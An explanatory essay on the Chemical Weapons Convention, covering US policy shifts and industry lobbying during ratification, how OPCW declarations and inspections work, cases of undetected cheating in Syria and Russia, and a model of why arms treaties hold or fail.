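At first, President Bush wanted both the treaty and a small reserve of chemical weapons. He told the UN General Assembly in September 1989 that the United States would destroy 98 per cent of its stockpile within eight years of the treaty taking effect, provided that the Soviet Union joined. It would destroy the last 2 per cent only after every country able to make chemical weapons had joined too. The American stockpile held roughly 30,000 tons of agent, so 2 per cent was about 600 tons, enough to retaliate in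 kind against a smaller enemy. The White House also hoped that keeping this reserve would press reluctant states to join.

Other governments disliked the plan. If the United States could keep gas until every country joined, so could any other owner, and a single holdout could preserve the stockpiles indefinitely. The plan also resembled the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows some members to have nuclear weapons and forbids the others from having them. A government without gas had little reason to accept inspectors under a treaty that let the United States keep some.

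The United States had kept chemical weapons mainly in case of a Soviet attack on Western Europe, in which both sides expected gas to be used. That purpose disappeared as the Warsaw Pact fell apart in 1989 and 1990, and American troops removed their chemical shells from West Germany. In June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev agreed that both countries would stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each by the end of 2002. The agreement never took effect, but the United States did stop production.

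In early 1991 American forces defeated Iraq, which had gas but did not use it against them. Historians still argue about why Iraq held back, and nuclear weapons may have played a part. Still, the United States had won in weeks without threatening to use gas. American commanders had feared Iraqi gas because protective suits slow troops down, which most hurts an army that relies on rapid movement. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition, later supported the treaty and said that Americans did not need chemical weapons for future wars.

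On 13 May 1991, Bush dropped the demand to keep 2 per cent of the stockpile and promised to destroy all of it within ten years of the treaty taking effect. He also gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that opposed the treaty, regarded this as a unilateral concession. It blamed this and the American retreat from inspections "any time, anywhere" for speeding up the talks. The negotiators finished in September 1992, after more than two decades.

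American generals wanted new chemical weapons until about 1990, so the United States did not see them as having low military value in these years. Bush gave them up because the United States had other ways to win, while its enemies might not. With the best conventional army in the world, it gained more from taking chemical weapons away from Iraq than it lost by giving up its own, provided that other countries actually gave up theirs. The United States therefore wanted inspectors for this treaty, though it had not asked for them in 1971.

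### Trade with outsiders

When Bush gave up the 2 per cent, he proposed that treaty members instead press holdouts by refusing to trade in the relevant chemicals with them. The final treaty included this idea. *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the American rules that carry it out, ban exports of Schedule 1 chemicals, the weapons themselves and their closest ingredients, to any non-member. Since 28 April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, they have also banned trade with non-members in Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some commercial uses. Sellers of Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, need a certificate stating what the foreign buyer will do with them.

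The American government had designed this penalty for countries like Iraq, but it would also hit the United States if the Senate rejected the treaty. The CMA made this one of its main arguments for ratification. In September 1996 it estimated that American companies might lose $600 million a year in exports.

Jesse Helms, the treaty's chief opponent and chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, challenged the figure at a hearing on 15 April 1997, pointing out that the association had since put the upper limit on lost sales at $227 million. Webber then corrected the record, explaining that the $500 million to $600 million included American firms' imports as well as their exports. The two figures are compatible if imports made up more than half of the total.

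Even the uncorrected figure was small beside the industry's $60 billion of yearly exports:

| Estimate | What it covered | Share of yearly chemical exports |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million, September 1996 | Exports, as first presented | 1 per cent |
| $227 million, March 1997 | Upper limit on lost sales, as Helms quoted it | 0.4 per cent |
| $500–600 million, April 1997 | Imports and exports together | Not comparable |

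The losses would also not have begun until 2000. Helms further objected that a single pesticide, amiton, accounted for more than half of the new figure and that nearly all of it went to countries outside the treaty. Webber could not answer, and his promised analysis did not reach the committee in time for printing. If Helms was right, staying out would have protected those sales, because the buyers had no duty to stop buying, while joining would have ended them, because members may not sell such chemicals to nonmembers.

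The CMA called its estimate the tip of the iceberg, and the losses that were harder to measure may well have been larger. In 1996 the heads of 53 chemical companies warned that the industry could lose its standing as the world's preferred supplier. Being grouped with Iraq and Libya outside a chemical weapons ban would also have brought the kind of publicity the industry had spent 20 years trying to escape. A senator still cited the incorrect figure of $600 million a year in lost exports on 23 April, eight days after Webber corrected it (Congressional Record, 1997).

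Critics suspected a different commercial motive. Another Heritage Foundation paper suggested that the association wanted to sell dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran, and the publisher Steve Forbes spoke of blood money. Webber said he was outraged. A milder version of this suspicion had some basis. The Office of Technology Assessment had written in 1993 that the treaty might eventually loosen American export controls on trade with other members, and that this gave companies a strong incentive to support it. By 1997 the Clinton administration was assuring senators that the controls would stay. The companies kept lobbying for the treaty anyway, so looser controls can't have been their main reason.

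### The second Senate fight

Supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention expected an easy vote after Bush signed it in January 1993. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the intelligence agencies, the chemical industry and, in one poll, 84 per cent of the public supported it. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) describes how it nearly failed. President Clinton did little for the treaty until Republicans won the Senate in 1994, and then Helms held it in committee. The White House had to withdraw it days before a scheduled vote in September 1996, during the presidential campaign.

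Industry support helped surprisingly little at that stage. That August, Republican staff were refusing to meet the industry's lobbyists, which Krepon and colleagues call close to heresy in an election season. Remillard (1997), in *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*, quotes an association leader saying that senators were always surprised that the industry supported the treaty.

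The treaty's opponents focused on small firms. Helms said that the association spoke for 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, argued that big companies cope well with regulation and even profit from it, because it keeps smaller rivals out. His point is fair about regulation in general, but it fits this treaty badly. More than 90 per cent of the roughly 2,000 sites that would have to report needed only a three-page form, and the government expected about 40 routine inspections a year. *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a fact sheet from the campaign, adds that a trade group of more than 260 mostly small chemical makers was in favour. PhRMA also supported the treaty, though it would soon resist visits to its own members under the biological protocol.

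Some of the opposing businessmen did not know what the treaty required. One owned a company that made plastic pipe, and Senator Joseph Biden told the committee that the company would face no inspections. But Biden agreed that Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical in Houston had a legitimate concern. Johnson feared that a visitor could copy his processes just by seeing the layout and the temperatures. Even executives at the same firm could disagree about the treaty. Bailey read out a letter from the president of Sterling Chemicals expressing serious misgivings, and Webber replied that one of the president's senior colleagues had just signed the association's endorsement.

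The deadline did more than the lobbying to get the treaty through the Senate. Hungary became the 65th country to ratify on 31 October 1996, so the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. Clinton's new cabinet began campaigning for it, Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, negotiated for concessions, and the White House made concessions to Helms, who wanted to reorganise the State Department. The Senate approved the treaty on the evening of 24 April by 74 votes to 26, with Republicans voting 29 to 26 in favour (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification*, 1997).

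The treaty does not allow reservations, so senators wrote 28 conditions instead. Congress added more protection in its October 1998 law implementing the treaty.

| Protection | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and exemptions | Treaty and its members' later decisions | Oil refineries, plastics makers and breweries have nothing to report |
| Facility agreements | Treaty | Plants help to settle in advance what inspectors may see on routine visits |
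| Managed access | Treaty | The host can shield unrelated secrets during a challenge inspection |
| Warrants | Senate condition | If an owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause |
| Export controls | Senate condition | The United States keeps its own controls and those it shares with the Australia Group |
| Samples | Senate condition and 1998 law | No sample that inspectors take in the United States may leave the country for analysis |
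| Right of refusal | 1998 law | The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security |

The companies had fought for the first three, which did the treaty little harm. The last two did more. Krepon and colleagues thought the ban on exporting samples set a truly damaging precedent, which China, Russia and Iran would probably follow. Samples matter most when the host country is hiding something, and inspectors who can't send them to an independent laboratory abroad must rely on equipment at the site or on a laboratory in that country. Republican senators had not insisted on the ban, but the White House's national security staff offered it before anyone forced them to.

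The right of refusal contradicts the treaty, which obliges members to admit challenge inspectors. In 1984 the United States had demanded inspections at any time and place. The Senate still wanted such inspections of other countries, and another of its conditions required the president to seek a challenge inspection urgently whenever there was persuasive evidence of cheating.

### Did the industry lead or follow?

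This history can be explained without giving the companies any influence. In the 1920s the Army wanted gas, and the industry helped it. After the Cold War the Army could do without gas, and the industry agreed with the Army again. The main turning points were government decisions, such as Gorbachev's acceptance of inspections and Bush's change of policy in 1991. The United States had also presented its draft treaty three years before the CMA adopted its formal policy.

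This account fits the 1920s poorly because the government was divided. The president's diplomats signed the Protocol, but an Army branch campaigned against it. The Senate had accepted nearly the same ban in 1922, before Fries and his allies organised against such a ban. Other things had changed by 1926, and approving the earlier treaty had no practical consequences because it never took effect. Even so, the lobbying is the most obvious difference between the two votes.

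The explanation that companies simply followed the government also does not fit the later period well. If they had, they would have sold the Army thionyl chloride in 1990, and their associations would not have asked in 1991 for wider inspections than American officials were willing to accept.

*Dual Use Deception* (2023) offers a third explanation, based on the technology itself. Vaynman and Volpe argue that some technologies make the transparency-security trade-off much harsher than others, and they hold politics and lobbying constant to isolate this effect. The chemical talks suggest that negotiators can partly control how much an inspection reveals. The companies knew which valves, temperatures and records were worth hiding, and the diplomats mostly did not. Carpenter said that industry experts had brought the diplomats "to reality" about what would work in a plant.

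The chemical companies could quite possibly have stopped the treaty, though they probably could not have produced it, and in 1996 they could not even get senators to vote on it. Ratification needed 67 votes and got 74, so eight changed votes would have defeated it. Opponents had devoted a whole hearing to the harm they said the treaty would do to American business, but their difficulty throughout was that the industry most affected supported it.

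## How does the chemical convention check compliance, and what has it missed?

Since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, its inspectors have watched eight states destroy every chemical weapon those states declared. The inspectors have had far less success finding weapons that governments did not declare. They doubted Syria's declaration from 2014 onwards, but found hidden bombs there only in 2026, after the government that hid them had fallen.

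### What states declare

Each member runs a national authority, an office that collects reports from companies and public laboratories and passes them to the OPCW. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare any chemical weapons it holds and any plant it has used to make them since 1946. Every year after that, it must declare civilian sites that handle certain chemicals above certain quantities.

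The treaty sorts those chemicals into three schedules, from the weapons themselves in Schedule 1 to bulk industrial chemicals in Schedule 3. A state may keep no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics.

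A fourth class has no list of chemicals and covers plants that synthesise large amounts of almost any organic (carbon-based) chemical. The American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explain that the aim is to identify plants capable of making weapons or their ingredients, whatever they make now. The threshold is lower for compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because these elements occur in nerve agents and mustard.

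| Class | Examples | Yearly amount that a site must declare | Yearly amount that allows inspection | Minimum notice | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard, ricin | 100 grams | Any declared site | 24 hours | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, amiton | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times as much | 48 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, chloropicrin | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 10 |
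| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents, dyes and drug ingredients | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 130 |

The thresholds show that the drafters feared production on the scale an army needs. A plant can make 900 kilograms of some Schedule 2 ingredients in a year without declaring it, although a few milligrams of VX can kill. Routine checks would therefore probably miss a laboratory making only enough for an assassination.

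### One plant, from form to report

Suppose a company near Antwerp makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and sells it to ink manufacturers. Iraq turned this solvent into mustard agent in the 1980s, and the convention lists it on Schedule 2.

Each autumn the company sends the Belgian national authority a forecast for the coming year. Early in the new year it reports how much of the chemical it made in the previous year, what the buyers wanted it for and which countries it went to. Belgium sends the figures to The Hague, where officials can compare Belgian exports with the imports that other members report. The two figures often differ, usually because governments count in different ways, so a mismatch rarely proves anything.

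Forty tonnes is above the ten-tonne threshold for this chemical, so inspectors may come, at most twice a year. The Belgian authority gets at least 48 hours' notice and sends its own officials to escort the team. Companies can prepare well in advance with a UK government guide (2016), which has separate advice for each class of plant and a copy of the form that inspectors fill in.

The visit starts with a briefing of up to three hours on safety, the layout and the process. The inspectors then follow the material from the delivery bay through the reactors and pipes to the storage tanks and the waste plant. They check that the site makes nothing on Schedule 1, that its output matches its declaration and that no thiodiglycol is missing. If the company bought enough raw material for 60 tonnes, the managers have to explain the extra 20. The inspectors would also question any protective equipment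 that is not needed to make an ink solvent.

The team can ask for photographs and samples, which the company's staff normally take while the inspectors watch. Sampling is rare. The OPCW planned only six missions with sampling and analysis in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). On most visits, inspectors therefore rely on what they see and on the company's paperwork.

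The inspectors must leave within 96 hours. Within another day they review their preliminary findings with the company and the Belgian officials, and both sides sign the document. The inspectors then have ten days to write the final report, and Belgium can attach comments before it goes to the director-general. OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) include a line for the level of secrecy, which runs from unclassified to "highly protected". If the inspectors find a discrepancy, they record it in the report and Belgium has to resolve it. Most discrepancies are mistakes in the declaration.

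A company that made an unlisted solvent would face a lighter inspection, with five days' notice and a visit of no more than 24 hours. Members declare roughly 4,000 sites of this kind that inspectors may visit, so at 130 visits a year, each would be inspected about once every 30 years on average. That is close to the 28 years that Pearson and his colleagues calculated for the average site under the rejected biological protocol. The OPCW does not choose sites purely at random, so those with more worrying features should be inspected sooner.

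### Staff and money

The OPCW has about 500 staff. In his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), then Director-General Fernando Arias reported 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025. Before the pandemic there were 241 per year. The OPCW plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but Arias warned that travel costs and poor security in several countries might prevent it from meeting the 2026 target.

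India pressed for a return to 241 inspections a year in its statement on the *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention records that Indian plants had received 383 inspections by June 2024, more than half of them at sites making unlisted chemicals.

Members approved a 2026 budget of 82.9 million euros, including 33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). The draft 2025 budget was 87.6 million (OPCW, 2024). Thirty-two members were behind on their payments when the new budget passed. A month earlier, late payments had forced the OPCW to spend its entire reserve, which covers about five weeks at best.

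### The inspection that nobody has asked for

Routine inspectors go only to declared sites, but any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The demand goes to the director-general and the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The council has 12 hours to block the inspection, which takes 31 votes, three-quarters of all its members. The accuser and the accused cannot vote. A complaint under the biological convention is much easier to block, because any permanent member of the Security Council can veto it.

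The accused state may get only 12 hours' warning before the team lands. It can then dispute the boundary of the site, and has up to 108 hours after the landing before it must let the team inside. The delay could give it time to hide things, but within 12 hours of the team's arrival it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, and the inspectors can then watch the exits and search departing vehicles. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours to inspect.

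The rules on managed access apply throughout. The host can cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers and limit the analysis of samples to the chemicals that the treaty covers. It can also let the inspectors pick a certain number of rooms at random and keep the others closed. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that nothing there breaks the treaty. These rules could protect most of a submarine base's secrets, but they could perhaps also keep inspectors from finding a few grams of nerve agent in a cupboard.

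As far as the public record shows, no state had requested a challenge inspection by December 2026. The OPCW still prepares for one, and its *Inspector (P-3)* job notice lists readiness for it among the Inspectorate's duties.

### The weapons that states declared

Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student delegates. Nearly all of it belonged to Russia and the United States. The treaty required its destruction by 2007. Members extended the deadline to 2012, but both countries missed it. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023. Inspectors watched the destruction at the plants and checked the quantities against the declarations.

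Confirming the destruction of declared weapons is the best part of the convention's record. Inspectors could do this because a declared shell has a serial history and a known location. Some old weapons remain, including many of the shells that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. By January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far.

Caves and Carus (2022) point out in *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order* that no member was known to have used chemical weapons in the treaty's first 15 years. But some cheating had occurred. Libya declared a stock of mustard agent after joining in 2004, and when rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government reported more mustard agent and several hundred shells that he had kept back.

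### Syria

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed more than 1,000 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, by the American estimate. The United States threatened air strikes. Under American and Russian pressure, Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention that September and declared a stockpile and 26 locations. In under a year, during a civil war, it gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, which other countries took out of Syria in 2014 and destroyed. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

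Syria had not given up its entire chemical weapons programme. From 2014 onwards, OPCW staff raised 26 problems with its declaration, and they had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The rest involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might have hidden.

The attacks also continued. Government aircraft dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing more than 80 people, and chlorine on Douma a year later. Most of the later attacks used chlorine, which Syria could lawfully hold for treating water. Investigators are still examining these attacks. In January 2026 the OPCW reported that a Syrian air force helicopter had probably dropped the gas cylinder that struck a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016 and injured 35 people.

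Establishing who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria became a political fight. A joint UN and OPCW team investigated until November 2017, when its mandate ran out because of divisions in the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *Collateral Damage?* singles out Russian criticism. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to set up their own team, which Assad's government never let into the country. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and answer the open questions. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights, the first time they had done this to a member.

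After 2016, inspectors did get into some suspect sites, repeatedly visiting two laboratories of the Scientific Studies and Research Center, the institute central to the weapons programme. They reported nothing improper at the Barzah laboratory, which American missiles destroyed in April 2018. The work may have moved elsewhere, or American intelligence may have been out of date, but the inspectors could report only what they had seen.

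Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. They now believe that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 Assad declared may have played some part in the programme. In May 2026 they reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites in the coastal and central regions. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) puts the number at more than 70. It also lists ingredients for sarin, as well as hexamine, a stabiliser that had already linked Assad's forces to earlier attacks. Some of the rockets were the type that hit Ghouta, according to *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (UN News, 2026). Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself".

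Inspectors have also had trouble with cooperative hosts. In January 2026 they arrived at a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, and their escorts told them the cylinders were gone. Somebody had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier, although the OPCW had asked the authorities to keep them safe.

In July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. These were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified since 2014, as L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026) reports. The rest of the work depends largely on donations. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Washington also dropped its sanctions on 266 employees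 of the research centre in June 2025 without explaining why, as Koblentz, Earnhardt and Keep (2026) describe in *Why Did the United States Lift Sanctions on Assad's Chemical Weapons Scientists?*

The inspectors knew within a year that Syria's account was inconsistent, a real achievement for a team that relied on the Syrian government for access. But they could not find where the weapons were hidden. In both Libya and Syria, the hidden weapons came to light only when a new government had reason to expose the old one.

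### Novichok

Soviet chemists developed a family of nerve agents, later known as Novichoks, in the last two decades of the Cold War. One of them, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the work in 1992. Russia never declared it, and the convention's schedules did not list the agents. Western governments apparently avoided raising this at the OPCW, partly because adding the agents to a public list would have publicized their formulas. The general purpose criterion banned them anyway, but no company or customs officer had a duty to report them.

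In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed the last of its 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, in Salisbury, England, somebody put a Novichok nerve agent on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. He and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to them, died that July after her partner found the discarded perfume bottle that had held the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. OPCW laboratories confirmed which chemical it was, but they had no mandate to say who had made it.

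Members added the Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019, their first change to the lists. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia, and laboratories in several countries found a Novichok in his samples. Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia at the OPCW in 2021, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later five European governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog and once considered as a painkiller. Arias said it is more toxic than VX, but it is not on any of the convention's schedules. He replied to the announcement that poisoning someone with it would count as using a chemical weapon whether it came from a frog or a laboratory. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists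 and two laboratories over the two poisons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

These cases show a limit that better inspections would not remove. The quantities were tiny, and the weapons probably came from state laboratories that also do lawful defensive work, so inspectors could have missed them even after correctly counting every shell in Russia.

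### Ukraine

The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. One reason is that soldiers under a gas attack cannot immediately tell which gas it is and may reply with something worse. Tear gas can also drive soldiers out of trenches, where they are easier to shoot.

In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed CS, a common tear gas, in grenades and soil that Ukrainian investigators had collected at the front. Two laboratories tested the samples independently each time. The OPCW did not say who had used the gas, because Ukraine had asked it only to identify the chemical. In May 2024, the United States had accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a Schedule 3 choking agent used in the First World War, and imposed sanctions.

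Ukraine has documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian use of chemical munitions, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). The count comes from a government at war, and outsiders have checked only a handful of the cases. In November 2026 Ukraine gave the OPCW's members a 79-page investigation that blames Russian troops for a tear gas attack in 2024. The OPCW helped with the investigation and found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the document. Russia's envoy called its evidence fabricated. Russia also makes accusations against Ukraine, and in July 2025 it asked for its own OPCW visit. The two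 sides were still discussing the terms the following March.

Routine inspections also do not cover tear gas, the chemical inspectors have confirmed most often on the Ukrainian battlefield. States declare which riot control agents they hold, but inspectors do not visit the stocks. In 2025, Arias asked members to close this gap.

The OPCW cannot open an inquiry by itself, which has limited its response in Sudan. Chad, Benin and Mauritania asked Sudan's government in 2025 to explain reports of chemical attacks, but by March 2026 the OPCW had received no request with enough evidence to go further. The OPCW's power to name culprits covers only Syria, and its members would have to vote to extend it to another country.

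### Why nobody calls a challenge

A government that demands a challenge inspection takes a risk. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can cite their report for years. The accuser may also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and the accused may respond by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's own bases. Many governments prefer to raise a suspicion in private, where the other side can fix the problem and call it a mistake without losing face. Because nobody has used the procedure, the first request would also look extraordinary, which makes it harder to make.

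In the worst cases, though, governments suspected a violation without needing a challenge inspection, but they had no agreed response. After Salisbury, Britain had the poison, and searching a Russian laboratory months later would have added little. In Syria, the convention's members had already given inspectors unusual rights in 2013, including access to sites that other states named.

The OPCW can suspend a member's rights and refer a grave case to the Security Council. Wasil (2024) concludes in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that enforcement beyond this depends on the great powers. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council and can protect itself there. That leaves action by individual governments or groups of them, such as American air strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018, sanctions on named officials, and votes. Russia lost its Executive Council seat in 2023 and in November 2025 failed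 for the third time in a row to win one, while Ukraine won a seat (Particle News' *Ukraine, Slovakia, Slovenia Win OPCW Council Seats as Russia Loses Bid Again*). A year later more than 30 countries were again calling on Russia to stop using chemical weapons, as Fenbert (2026) reports in *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*.

### Costly cheating or honest companies?

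Critics say the convention sends inspectors to honest companies while others cheat elsewhere. The record gives them a good deal of support, because none of the violations described here came to light through a routine visit to a commercial plant. Libya's were exposed after a revolution, Syria's through chemical attacks, discrepancies in its declarations and then another revolution, and Russia's through its victims. Sixty-two members still have incomplete laws to implement the treaty, or none, so some national authorities can know little about what their own companies make.

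Defenders reply that the treaty makes cheating small and expensive. Assad lost his declared stockpile but kept a remnant, and each of his later attacks killed far fewer people than the one at Ghouta. Russia has reportedly used grams of poison against individuals and grenades of tear gas or choking agent against trenches. In the 1980s, by contrast, both sides in Europe expected to fire thousands of tonnes of nerve gas.

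The scale of the violations fits the defenders' case, but other factors could explain much of it. Assad was winning his war with ordinary bombs and had reason to fear American missiles. Russia may see little use for nerve gas against an army with masks, and it has to consider how Ukraine's allies would react. Routine inspections of companies such as Belgian ink suppliers probably didn't influence either government's decisions.

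The convention's inspections, yearly declarations and trade reports may have affected where cheating took place. A government that wants tonnes of nerve agent could most easily make it in an ordinary chemical works, with ordinary suppliers and a believable civilian product. The checks make that riskier, so a cheat has to use military or secret state sites, which cost more and are harder to explain if someone finds them. Inspectors would see very little of this effect, because it consists of cheating that did not happen in civilian plants. The biological convention offers a rough comparison, since the Soviet Union hid much of its programme under that treaty inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. No member of the chemical convention is known to have hidden a weapons programme inside its civilian chemical industry.

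## Does military value predict which arms treaties work?

Military value is a fairly good guide to which weapons governments agree to ban, but a much worse guide to whether they keep the agreement. In 1922 the great naval powers limited their battleships, the most prized weapons of the day, and the limits restrained competition until the mid-1930s without any inspectors. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned weapons that nearly all of Nixon's advisers thought had little use.

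### The case for military value

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient prohibitions on poison to the treaties on landmines and cluster bombs. They think governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and that military value matters most. To work, a ban also needs a clear rule that armies can follow, a way to check that others comply and, ideally, few states whose agreement is essential.

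The record gives a good deal of support to Scharre and Lamberth's view that weapons of low military value are easier to ban. Most of the successful bans they found cover weapons that are not very effective. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, yet the states that have them have kept them, while nearly every state has renounced gas. Bans on weapons in Antarctica and on the moon succeeded, but weapons would have had little use there anyway. The ban on permanently blinding lasers allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, so armies gave up very little. Scharre and Lamberth also draw on the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who each listed the factors that make a weapon easy or hard to regulate and put effectiveness at or near the top.

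Scharre and Lamberth do not think military value alone determines whether arms control works. Gas is useful even when it kills nobody, because it forces the enemy into masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. Most states have given it up anyway, because of the suffering it causes and because an enemy might retaliate with gas. Fear of the enemy's response can also outweigh the usefulness of a minor weapon. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a bayonet with a saw on its back edge after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners who carried one.

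This record is hard to use for predicting success, partly because the result depends on how success is measured. Scharre and Lamberth call a treaty successful if it restrains what states do, and they count the ban on biological weapons among the most successful, though some states violated it. That judgement is reasonable if one counts the members that complied, but less so if one counts weapons, since the chief violator, the Soviet Union, expanded its programme after signing.

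The other difficulty is that people usually judge a weapon's value after it has been banned. American generals wanted new nerve gas shells through most of the 1980s. Thirty years later, after the army had destroyed its old shells and learned to plan without them, gas was a standard example of a weapon with little military use. The treaty caused some of that low value, so that part cannot explain the treaty.

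### When a deal holds without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat military value as one factor among several. They note that governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, even though rivals could often have reached the same balance of power with smaller forces on both sides. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. They respond that a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect its forces, so we still need to explain why states so rarely do.

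In their model, one state can arm and a rival monitors it. Each period, they divide something both want, such as territory or influence. Without a deal, the rival offers as little as it can, so the first state arms to get better terms. The rival then tolerates this, arms in reply or attacks, and both sides waste resources. Under a deal, the rival offers better terms from the start and the first state stays unarmed. If the rival catches the first state cheating, the better terms end. They get similar results when both states can arm and monitor each other.

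A deal without inspectors is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The numbers below are invented to show how the condition works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Visible weapon | Hidden weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a state cares about the next period compared with this one | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the rival notices secret work that has not yet succeeded | 0.5 | 0.02 |
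| S | What the two states together gain by avoiding an arms race or war | 2 | 0.5 |
| W − V | The prize for cheating: what the state gets with the weapon, minus what it gets if the deal collapses without it | 10 | 4 |
| k | Cost of one period of secret work | 0.3 | 0.05 |

If the states divide something worth 1 in each period and δ is 0.95, the discounted total over all periods is 20. The prize for the visible weapon is then half of that total, and the prize for the hidden one is a fifth.

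The right side of the condition is the temptation to cheat. The work succeeds with probability λ and the prize arrives a period later, so the state expects to gain δλ(W − V) and spends k on the attempt. For the visible weapon, the temptation is 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.3 = 0.65.

The left side is a cheat's expected loss. If the work succeeds, the rival finds out because the new weapon is obvious. If it fails, the rival may still notice it through spies or satellites. Once the rival finds out, the cheat loses its reward for good behaviour, which can be worth as much as S. For the visible weapon, the expected loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) × 2, or about 1.05. That is more than 0.65, so the deal holds.

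The temptation to cheat with the hidden weapon is 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 − 0.05, or 0.33. The expected loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) × 0.5, or about 0.06. Because the temptation is larger than the expected loss, the deal fails, even though the hidden weapon is worth less than half as much to a cheat as the other weapon.

Low military value does make a difference in this model if it is low enough. With the other numbers unchanged, a deal on the hidden weapon would hold without inspectors if the prize fell from 4 to about 1.1. Below about 0.5, the expected gain would not repay the cost of trying to build the weapon, so no state would build it or need a treaty. Coe and Vaynman set this last case aside as uninteresting, but it is the one people have in mind when they say that states easily ban what they do not value. They are right about weapons that every state thinks are worthless. Treaties are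 harder to reach on weapons that are worth something, cost little and leave few traces.

When a weapon is cheap, cheating on a treaty is more tempting. The treaty also offers less reward for compliance, because it saves little money if an arms race would have wasted little. The American germ weapons arsenal, for example, was so cheap that giving it up saved almost nothing.

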